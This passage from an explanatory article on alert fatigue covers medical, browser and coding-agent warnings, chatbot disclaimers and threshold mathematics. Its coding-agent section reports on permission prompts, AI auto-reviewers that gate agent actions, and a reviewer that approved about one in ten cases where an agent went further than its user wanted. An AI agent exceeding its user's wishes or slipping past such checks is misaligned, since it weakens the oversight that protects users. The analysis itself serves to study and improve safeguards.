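Overriding an alert can be the right decision, though. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged roughly half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A hospital therefore can't tell from its override rate alone whether the problem is careless doctors or useless alerts.

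Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) came closer to separating the causes in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. They studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them about overdue tests and similar matters. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But the study found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. These results fit overload and uninformative repetition better than simple habituation. A hospital can reduce overload and repetition without making any alert more accurate.

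### Browser warnings

Web browsers warn people about dangerous sites but usually let them continue. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed about 25 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through 7% of malware warnings and 9% of phishing warnings in Firefox, and 23% and 18% in Chrome. They heeded most of the warnings, which is evidence against the common belief that everyone ignores them.

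Users clicked through warnings about a site's security certificate much more often, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. These warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, often because the site's owner has made a harmless mistake. By default, Firefox saved the sites a user had already accepted, so its users saw fewer repeats. That may explain part of the gap, but the two browsers' warnings also looked different and took different numbers of clicks to dismiss.

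Click-through rates don't show whether people looked at the warning before clicking. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues used functional MRI to measure people's brain activity as they viewed security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and continued to fall after that. It fell much less for polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance each time.

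Brain activity can drop even in someone who intends to obey a warning, because a familiar image takes less effort to process. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) therefore tested behavior with a field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Over three weeks, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Adherence fell substantially when the warnings always looked the same, and considerably less when their appearance varied. In a separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking over five working days, attention partly recovered overnight. This suggests that spacing warnings further apart would help, in addition to redesigning them.

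Changing how warnings look slows habituation but doesn't stop it. People may eventually get used to the changes, which could also make an important warning harder to recognize. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that warns people about problems in replies from ChatGPT and Claude, puts more emphasis on showing fewer warnings. Its recommendations include prioritizing serious concerns, limiting repeats within a conversation, and letting users control how often warnings appear.

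### Approval prompts from coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software for a developer, so it can also delete files or leak passwords. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before most commands. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) acknowledged that constant requests could lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic introduced a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work without asking because it can't reach anything outside.

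Users approved 93% of the prompts they saw, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reader would have approved them too, so these rates don't prove that anyone was inattentive. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. They were willing to say no, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

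Anthropic then tested this directly by hiring 1,053 people to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The decline is consistent with habituation, though tiredness could have contributed. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so the decline explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command. They were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where they had little to lose. And Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was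 about to replace these prompts with its own product. Real users are probably more careful than the testers, but they would have to be far more careful for manual approval to be a strong safeguard.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers nearly all of those rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let its agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python". Such a rule stops the prompts but also removes most of the protection, so too many prompts can leave people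 less protected than a few well-chosen ones would.

Fewer approvals don't always mean less oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code. New users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it 9% of the time, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for problems.

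Both companies responded by giving the routine decisions to another AI model. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 went beyond the sandbox and would each have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so the user had to deal with only three. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers had seen.

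A person who gets three prompts instead of 720 has a much better reason to read each one, but also depends far more on the reviewer being right when it sends no prompt. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases where an agent went further than its user wanted, the reviewer wrongly approved about one in ten. In real use, nobody would have received a prompt about those cases.

### The routine disclaimer

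The standard disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and can't give medical advice," is a chatbot's equivalent of the constant alarm. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional. The share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

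The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline continued across several companies. None of the 2025 models gave a disclaimer on questions about emergencies. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26–69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

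Other studies found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions about back pain. The models gave health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, older models added disclaimers to between 60% and 97% of their answers about children's hip X-rays. The rate evidently depends on the question, how researchers word it and what they count as a disclaimer, so Sharma's figures are better evidence of a trend than of how often a typical user sees a disclaimer.

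Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, which chatbots still gave often. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97% said to consult a medical professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse, although the researchers had rated 34% of the questions as low urgency. Advice to see a doctor may therefore have replaced "I'm not a doctor" as the routine message.

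The second message is more useful, but users learn little from it when a chatbot gives it 97% of the time. The models did use stronger wording for more urgent cases, but a user sees one reply at a time and can't know that "you should see a doctor" is close to the mildest thing the chatbot ever says about symptoms. Someone who has read it after asking about a rash, a sore knee and a cough may skim past it when asking about chest pain.

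There is little good evidence on whether readers notice disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or missing altogether. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But they gave an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold, so the ratings are weak evidence of what people noticed. A study of whether readers notice disclaimers would need eye tracking, or at least a question about what the disclaimer said.

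There is better evidence that readers respond to hedges that distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew the right answers added hedges only to an AI system's wrong ones. People's acceptance of those wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the right answers. When the system placed the hedges itself, 69% of them fell on wrong answers and the benefit was smaller. Acceptance of the right answers it mistakenly hedged dropped from 87% to 49%. The differences between this version and the one without hedges weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that a misplaced hedge could make people much less likely to accept a right answer.

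Ordinary medical disclaimers may not indicate which answers are risky. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful, so a reader who ignored the disclaimers would have lost almost no information about which answers might be harmful. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but any developer could run the same check with more cases.

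Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, and they want it to adapt to the seriousness of the case. The research on habituation supports the second proposal much better than the first. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a fixed disclaimer on chatbot advice, cautions that the disclaimer's effect may not last in long-term use and suggests showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. Removing routine disclaimers would plausibly make a flat warning stand out more, but none of these studies tested that.

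### The alarm budget

An alarm budget is a limit on how many warnings a person receives in a given period, such as an hour or a month. The developer first decides how many warnings the person can properly handle, then finds the threshold that keeps the total, including both hits and false alarms, within that limit. Developers often instead choose a false alarm rate that sounds low and leave the user to cope with the result.

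Suppose the 10,000 cases in the earlier example arrive over a month, and a team has time to investigate 300 warnings. The strict setting fits, with 278. The loose setting produces 1,085, so the team would have to leave most of them unopened. If it picked 300 at random, it would find about 26 of the 100 emergencies, compared with 80 at the strict setting. The loose setting detects more emergencies, but the people using it would find far fewer. (Ranking the warnings by probability would avoid most of this loss, because the team could start at the top.)

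A limit on false alarms is hardest to meet when a system monitors a continuous stream, because it checks so many harmless cases. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, built a system that listens for vehicles hidden behind buildings at junctions and warns the driver before they come into view. They divided the sound into short windows and capped the share of hazard-free windows in which the system could raise an alarm. Caps of 1%, 2% and 5% gave 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour.

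At the 2% cap, the system gives a false alarm about every 34 seconds. It processes new sound every tenth of a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 2% means 720 wrongly flagged windows an hour. Several flagged windows in a row count as one alarm, so there are fewer alarms than flagged windows. Drivers would not tolerate such frequent false alarms for long, even though the system detected 88% of the hidden vehicles and gave an average of 1.7 seconds' warning. Xu and Sankar recognize the problem and recommend that designers choose the cap based on alarms per hour.

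Their hourly figures are very uncertain, however. The hazard-free recordings lasted just over six minutes (0.103 hours), so a single alarm counts as 9.7 an hour. The three figures correspond to about 6, 11 and 27 alarms. At the 2% cap, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 214 alarms an hour. The figures also come from a stationary car. When the car moved, its own noise interfered, and the system detected only 29% of hidden vehicles at the same cap.

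Six minutes of sound was too little to show that the system met a realistic limit on false alarms. Even with no false alarms, the researchers could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 29 an hour. To show that it was below one an hour, they would have needed about three hours of hazard-free sound with no false alarms. The lower the limit, the more hazard-free data a developer has to collect, and test sets consisting mostly of emergencies contain very little of it.

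The same arithmetic applies to coding agents. Anthropic reduced auto mode's false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by having a second, slower check review whatever the first one flagged, though this also let more dangerous actions through. Even at the lower rate, a long session with 500 checked actions would have about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Anthropic therefore limited the disruption from each false alarm. When an action is blocked, Claude normally looks for another approach, and the user is alerted only if the blocks keep coming.

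Raising the threshold is only one way to stay within a budget. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises companies whose reviewer checks too many mundane actions to "fix the boundary first", so that safe, common work never comes up for review. This is better than teaching the reviewer to be lenient, because it removes harmless cases without making the reviewer less likely to catch a dangerous one among the rest.

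Software can also limit how many of its warnings interrupt people. *AWARE* (Melvin and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a rule for emergency alerts on phones. A phone would interrupt its owner only if the new alert was important enough, the phone hadn't reached its limit on alerts per minute, and it hadn't just shown an alert about the same event. Melvin and Nguyen switched these interruptions off in their simulations, so the rule is untested. As written, it would also let a burst of moderate alerts use up the limit just before an extreme one arrived. The paper also recommends that the most urgent alerts should still get through, and any real system would need that exception.

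An alarm budget should cover everything that interrupts a person, since a nurse hears the infusion pump and the ventilator as well as the heart monitor. If ten manufacturers each allow five false alarms an hour, every product may look reasonable, but the nurse will still hear 50 an hour. Someone at the hospital has to set the total and divide it among the devices.

Even with a well-chosen budget, a team may miss too many emergencies. The strict setting fits the team's budget of 300 but still misses 20 emergencies. If that is too many, the team needs more people or a better detector.

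## Setting the threshold for a flat warning

A developer can start choosing a warning threshold from two numbers: C, the cost of taking precautions, and L, the loss that the precautions would prevent. Someone who takes precautions pays C whether or not the danger is real. Someone who doesn't will lose L if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of danger is p, they lose p × L on average. Precautions are worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means when

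p > C ÷ L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. If an hour outside does 1 unit of harm and staying in a house full of carbon monoxide does 100, people should leave whenever the chance of a leak is above 1%. The 30% chance in the heater example is far above that.

Weather researchers have used this rule for about a century. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to Aesop's shepherd boy. They priced an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three lost sheep at $600, which gives a ratio of 10%. The boy should then have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his cries could have been false.

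AI researchers often write the rule differently. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied how language models decide whether to send patients to an emergency department. Their threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, this threshold is one in eleven, or 9.1%, while C/L gives 10%. The two formulas agree if they count costs in the same way. A person who heeds a correct warning still bears C, so a miss costs only L − C more than a hit, and the sum becomes C + (L − C) = L. The difference hardly matters when L is much larger than C.

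### The rule applied to the 10,000 cases

If C = 1, L = 100 and everyone obeys every warning, the 95 hits at the loose setting prevent 9,500 units of loss. The 1,085 warnings require 1,085 units of precautions, which leaves a net saving of 8,415. At the strict setting, the net saving is 8,000 − 278, or 7,722. The loose setting is better by 693 units, even though more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. One in 54 of its 807 extra warnings is for a real emergency, and one in 100 would have been enough to justify them.

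A low threshold is still different from warning everybody, which would save nothing in this example. The base rate is also 1%, so 10,000 sets of precautions would cost the same as the 100 losses they prevented.

The result is sensitive to C. If precautions cost 2 units instead of 1, the strict setting wins by 7,444 to 7,330. The cost of spending an hour outside could easily differ by more than that between a mild evening and a blizzard with a newborn. Few developers will know C to within a factor of two, and L may include deaths, which many people are reluctant to put a value on. But any threshold implies some ratio between C and L, even if the developer never states it.

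### When false alarms reduce compliance

Not everyone obeys warnings. Let G be the saving under full compliance, and let q(r) be the share of people who comply when the false alarm ratio is r. People who ignore a warning pay nothing for precautions and get no protection, just as if the system had stayed silent. The actual saving is therefore

V = q(r) × G

Under full compliance, the best threshold is exactly C/L. Raising it slightly removes only the warnings where the danger was just likely enough to justify precautions, so it barely reduces G. Those warnings were also the most likely to be false, so removing them lowers the false alarm ratio and makes people more likely to obey the remaining warnings. The gain in compliance is larger than the tiny loss in G. Lowering the threshold below C/L would reduce both G and compliance. So whenever compliance falls as the false alarm ratio rises, the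 best threshold is above C/L.

Calculus gives the same answer. As the threshold rises, V changes at the rate q′G + qG′, where the primes mark derivatives with respect to the threshold. When the threshold is C/L, G is at its peak, so G′ is zero. Compliance rises with the threshold, so q′ is positive and V is still increasing.

This argument assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate and that its cases include some just above C/L as well as obvious ones. It also assumes that people are as likely to ignore a real warning as a false one, which wasn't true of the air-traffic controllers who could check alerts against their own screens. Finally, it assumes that compliance depends only on the false alarm ratio. Missed tornadoes also lowered people's trust in the Weather Service. If misses reduce compliance too, raising the threshold loses some credibility through more misses while gaining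 some through fewer false alarms. If the effect of misses is strong enough, the best threshold could be below C/L.

The simplest formula for compliance is q = 1 − kr, where q is the share of people who obey a warning, r is the share of past warnings that were false, and k measures how steeply compliance falls as r rises. At k = 0.5, half of the people would still obey a system whose warnings had all been false.

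| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Saving under full compliance (G) | 8,415 | 7,722 |
| False alarm ratio (r) | 91.2% | 71.2% |
| Compliance at k = 0.5 | 54.4% | 64.4% |
| Actual saving (V) | 4,576 | 4,972 |

The strict setting now does better. The two settings tie when k is about 0.32, with compliance at 71% for the loose setting and 77% for the strict one. This relative fall of 8% is about half the one-sixth fall calculated earlier, because this comparison also counts the burden of 807 extra sets of precautions.

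### How large k might be

None of the field studies of tornado warnings measured k, but a developer can calculate it from the proportional fall in compliance that their results imply between the two settings. Trainor estimates that each extra point on the false alarm ratio lowers the odds of acting by about 2%. That implies a k of about 0.34 if 80% of people obey at the strict setting, or about 0.58 if half do, and the strict setting is better at either value. The larger of the two limits from Lim's surveys implies a k of at most 0.12 or 0.25, and at both of those values the loose setting is better.

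A third estimate falls in between. In Jauernic and Van Den Broeke's survey of 640 students, each extra point on the *perceived* false alarm ratio lowered the odds of sheltering by nearly 1%. If the real ratio had the same effect, k would be about 0.18 or 0.37. But the perceived ratio often has little to do with the real one, so this is weak evidence.

Evidence from floods is consistent with Trainor's but can't supply a number. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 Japanese municipalities after the 2018 floods. Those with higher false alarm ratios had more deaths, injuries and property losses, while missed events had no clear effect. However, the researchers had only one ratio for each of four prefectures, so the 127 municipalities shared at most four values. They also had to assume that the 2018 warnings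 were about as accurate as earlier ones.

Values of k from zero to 0.6 are consistent with at least some of this evidence, and the strict and loose settings tie at 0.32, near the middle of that range. Choosing the wrong one loses a fairly small share of the possible saving, about 8% for the strict setting if k is zero and about 13% for the loose setting if k is 0.58. A developer would often do better to spend time estimating C and L, or improving the detector, than refining k.

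### Models from weather and flood forecasting

Roulston and Smith reached a much higher threshold than this example suggests. In their simplest model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and compliance equals the threshold, so 30% of people obey a system that warns at 30%. If precautions cost almost nothing, the share of losses that fall above a threshold t is 1 − t². Multiplying this share by compliance gives t − t³, which is highest when t is about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggested that imperfect compliance might justify that threshold.

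The assumption that compliance equals t is extreme. In this model, the false alarm ratio r is (1 − t) ÷ 2, so the assumption means that q = 1 − 2r, or k = 2, and that nobody would obey a system that was wrong more than half the time. But many Americans take shelter from tornado warnings that are wrong three-quarters of the time. The 58% threshold therefore shows how far credibility could move a threshold, but it is a poor guide to where the threshold should be.

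Their more general model lets the developer vary how intolerant people are of false alarms and how rare confident forecasts are. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the adjustment helped most when confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant. In that case, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% increased compliance from 40% to 79% and cut the expected cost by more than half. But when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, the best adjustment reduced the expected cost by less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain warnings and the system could rarely issue one. At a cost-loss ratio of 50%, adjusting for credibility made little difference under any conditions.

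These models treat compliance as fixed for a given threshold, but trust changes with experience. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated a community over 1,000 years of floods. The community's trust in warnings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.1 after each correct warning and fell by 0.1 after each false alarm or miss. People's readiness to act was the average of this trust and their memory of past floods, which halved every 25 years without a flood. In one run, a series of false alarms over about ten years lowered trust so much that a flood 12 years later did more damage than it would have otherwise, despite a correct warning.

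Even when precautions cost nothing, the best threshold in this model was well above zero. The basic rule would have set it at zero, but each false alarm had what Sawada and colleagues call an "implicit cost", because it reduced trust and so led to more damage in later floods. The best threshold rose when false alarms hurt trust more than misses did, and fell when misses hurt it more. Trust also mattered more in places with high levees, where floods were rare and the system, like many chatbots, had few chances to win back trust with a correct warning.

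Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that they guessed the sizes of the changes in trust, and a false alarm can't lower trust by as much as a hit raises it in every system. If it did, trust would sink toward zero whenever more than half of the warnings were false, as in both settings in the example and in American tornado warnings. Either a hit raises trust much more than a false alarm lowers it, or trust depends on other things as well. A Japanese survey after a 1999 landslide disaster also casts doubt on how the model treats misses. According to Kotani and colleagues, people took evacuation advice more seriously after a missed event, presumably because it had reminded them that landslides happen.

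A developer who wants more than compliance might also exploit users' trust. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a seller who recommends products and can lie about their quality. The seller does best by lying often and letting trust fall to the lowest sustainable level when a bad purchase costs the buyer little, but by being as honest as possible when it costs the buyer a great deal. A company that profits when people heed its alerts, such as one selling security software, could have a similar incentive to exaggerate dangers when the precautions are cheap.

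### Readers whose costs differ

A flat warning gives everyone the same instruction, but people's cost-loss ratios vary. An office worker who disconnects a laptop after a security alert might lose ten minutes, while a hospital that disconnects its network may have to cancel surgeries. If the reader knows only that the system has issued a warning, the probability that the danger is real is the system's precision. Obeying is therefore worthwhile only if the precision is higher than the reader's cost-loss ratio.

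The loose setting has a precision of 8.8%, so a warning is worth obeying for someone with a ratio of 1% but not for someone with a ratio of 20%. The strict setting has a precision of 28.8%, so a warning is worth obeying for both. The savings below are for people who obey every warning, with L fixed at 100.

| Reader's cost-loss ratio | Saving at loose setting | Saving at strict setting | Reader's best choice |
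|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,392 | 7,972 | Obey loose warnings |
| 1% | 8,415 | 7,722 | Obey loose warnings |
| 5% | 4,075 | 6,610 | Obey strict warnings |
| 20% | −12,200 | 2,440 | Obey strict warnings |
| 40% | −33,900 | −3,120 | Ignore both |

The risk of an emergency when the system gives no warning must also be low enough for the reader to skip precautions. At the strict setting, about one in 490 cases without a warning (0.2%) is an emergency. That is too risky for someone with a ratio of 0.1%, who would save 9,000 units by ignoring the system and always taking precautions. The strict setting therefore helps only people with ratios between about 0.2% and 28.8%, and the loose setting only those with ratios between about 0.06% and 8.8%. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, similarly notes that no single accuracy score can indicate how useful a forecast is to a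 range of users.

Probabilities avoid this problem in principle. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1977 that completely reliable probability forecasts are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts at every cost-loss ratio. Readers can act whenever the probability exceeds their own ratio, whether that is 5% or 20%. They can't do this with a yes-or-no forecast because it leaves out the probability. In practice, ECMWF found that its ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give probabilities, was more valuable than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

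Murphy's result assumes that people know their own C/L and act on the number correctly, but the couple in the heater example might not. With a flat warning, the developer makes the calculation for them but has to guess their costs. Roulston and Smith therefore argued that forecasters should issue only probabilities unless they are prepared to state and justify their assumptions about users' costs and tolerance of false alarms.

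*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows when a rational person would follow a bare recommendation. It calls a signal "straightforward" if it recommends an action and the receiver always follows it. In the main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible from a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30, along with 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge knows how the investigation works but still convicts all 60, because half of them are guilty.

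A developer could do the same with warnings. For readers with a ratio of 20%, the strict setting, which produces 80 hits and 198 false alarms, could produce 320 false alarms before its precision fell to 20%. At that point, rational readers would still have no reason to disobey, but they would gain nothing from the system because the precautions would cost as much as the losses they prevented. The precision condition is therefore a minimum, and if a developer treats it as a target, people will obey the system without benefiting from it.

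Real people may also disobey a warning that meets the condition. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students choose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. When the cost was 75 tokens, some students got a recommendation to pay whenever the chance of loss was above 75%. In those rounds, the loss would have occurred about seven times in eight, so paying was the better choice. These students paid in 62% of those rounds, compared with 88% for students who saw the probability instead of a recommendation.

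Bolton and Katok found that earlier false alarms reduced compliance more when students saw only the recommendation. If that applies to warnings generally, k depends partly on what the warning includes, so a developer can reduce k by changing the warning's content without changing the threshold.

Where users fall into recognizable groups, the developer can set a threshold for each group. A hospital and a home user could run the same detector with different values of C. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with alerts in security operations centers, also suggests adjusting thresholds as risks change. But frequent changes would make it harder for users to learn how much a warning means.

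### Time, further information and reversibility

An assistant can often ask a question before deciding whether to warn. This may save many people from needless precautions, but it delays the warning for those in danger.

Suppose that C is 1 and L is 100, and that one question would rule out 80% of the harmless cases without ever ruling out a real one. Suppose also that waiting for the answer makes the warning too late in 10% of real emergencies. (All these figures are invented.) The average costs are:

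- warn now: 1
- ask first: 11p + 0.2(1 − p)
- say nothing: 100p

In a real emergency, asking first has an expected loss of 11, made up of 1 for the precautions and 10 for a 10% chance of losing 100. In a harmless case, the expected loss is 0.2, because one person in five still takes unnecessary precautions. The assistant should therefore say nothing when the probability of a real emergency is below about 0.2%, ask when it is between 0.2% and 7.4%, and warn immediately when it is above 7.4%. Adding the option to ask raises the threshold for a flat warning from 1% to 7.4%.

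If the danger moves faster, so that waiting makes the warning too late half the time, the range in which asking first is best shrinks to probabilities between 0.4% and 1.6%. If there is no time to ask, the threshold returns to 1%. The probability in the heater example is 30%, so under any of these assumptions the assistant should tell the couple to go outside and ask its questions once they are there.

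Having less time can also raise the threshold, because late precautions prevent less loss. Disconnecting a company's network might save all its files if an attacker is an hour from reaching them, but only half if the attacker is five minutes away. In the second case, L is half as large, which doubles the cost-loss ratio. If a precaution would come too late to help, the system should recommend something else, even when the danger is nearly certain.

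Precautions that people can easily undo have a lower C. Someone who holds a suspicious bank transfer for an hour can still send it later, but someone who cancels a house purchase may lose the house. If holding the transfer costs 1 unit, cancelling the purchase costs 50, and either would prevent a loss of 100, the thresholds are 1% and 50%. At a 10% chance of fraud, the system should flatly tell the customer to hold the transfer but shouldn't tell them to cancel the purchase. It can often be blunt at low probabilities if it recommends a precaution that is easy to undo. Holding the transfer also leaves time to find out more, which may be worth more than the protection itself.

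### When the probabilities are wrong

A threshold of 1% is useful only if the system can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. In a well-calibrated system, about 5% of the cases rated at 5% turn out to be emergencies. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) examined when AI agents should hand a decision to a person and showed that a constant bias in an agent's confidence has the same effect as moving the threshold. For example, if a warning system underestimates every danger by three percentage points, a threshold of 5% works like one of 8%.

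*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that an error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. The average size of the errors therefore doesn't determine how much harm they do. With a threshold of 1%, rating a 90% danger at 60% does no harm, but rating a 2% danger at 0.5% means a missed warning. A model could look well calibrated on average and still be unreliable at the low probabilities where most decisions about rare disasters fall. Checking this takes a lot of data, since even 1,000 cases correctly rated at 1% would contain only about ten emergencies.

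Developers can partly get around poor calibration by choosing the threshold from cases that experts have already reviewed. They state how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, try every possible threshold on the reviewed cases, and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm by that measure. Yamin and colleagues recommend this for hospitals, because most of the models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities but were good at ranking patients by risk. The threshold might be 20% for one model and 4% for another under the same policy.

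The method works only while the model still ranks cases well and its errors stay the same, so a developer should repeat it after every model update. It also needs enough varied emergencies. The main analysis in the triage study had 64 emergencies, but each case came in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's race or sex, so probably only four were distinct. A threshold based on so few might fail badly on other emergencies.

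If a developer doesn't set a threshold, the model will still behave as if it had one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate eight models had to be before they acted on their own judgment more often than they asked a person. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Two other models would have asked more often than not even if they were always right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted the result, so replacing one model with another could change a warning policy without anyone intending it.

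Telling the model how bad each outcome is helps, but not reliably. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the information alone raised the share only from 62% to 64%. In the triage study, more capable models generally adjusted their decisions in the right direction when given this kind of information, although Anthropic's Claude models adjusted less than they should have.

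Mentioning the stakes can also distort the probability itself. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability, then gave them the same evidence and told them how bad each kind of error would be. The probabilities shifted by far more than chance would explain. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. A model counts the stakes twice if it inflates the probability because the danger is serious and then applies a low threshold for the same reason.

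A safer design is to ask the model only for the probability, without mentioning C or L, and have ordinary software compare the answer with a threshold the developer has set from reviewed cases. The developer can then change C or L without retraining the model, and auditors can see which ratio the system uses.

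## Wording the warning: odds, instructions or both

Once the chance of danger is above the threshold, the developer still has to decide what the message should contain. Researchers who study emergencies mostly recommend clear instructions. Researchers who study forecasts have found that people can understand the odds and often make better decisions when they know them. A message can also combine a clear instruction with the odds of danger.

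### The case for orders and the case for odds

In an influential 1990 review of emergency warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen advised officials to be specific and certain, and to tell people exactly what to do. Their advice fits Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's Protective Action Decision Model, which *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) describes as a series of steps. People first have to receive a warning, notice it and understand it. They then form opinions about the threat, the possible precautions and whoever issued the warning. Then they act, try to manage their fear or look for more information, and those who look for more information often repeat the whole process. A vague message therefore delays people, because they have to find out for themselves what it left out.

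A University of South Florida survey after hurricanes Helene and Milton found that people are more likely to leave home when the information is clear, specific to their area and direct about the expected impact, according to WUSF's *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging* (2025).

The case for giving the odds rests on more experiments. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. Where researchers compared a simple probability with a yes-or-no forecast, people nearly always understood the probability better, trusted it more or made better decisions with it. The published version of the review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), reached the same conclusion, on the condition that forecasters present the numbers well. Britain's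 Met Office has since made a similar case from 25 years of research, as the World Meteorological Organization reports in *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026). However, the evidence is less independent than it looks, because more than half of the 15 studies that the 2020 review cites for its main comparison come from Susan Joslyn and her colleagues, who also ran the road-salting experiment.

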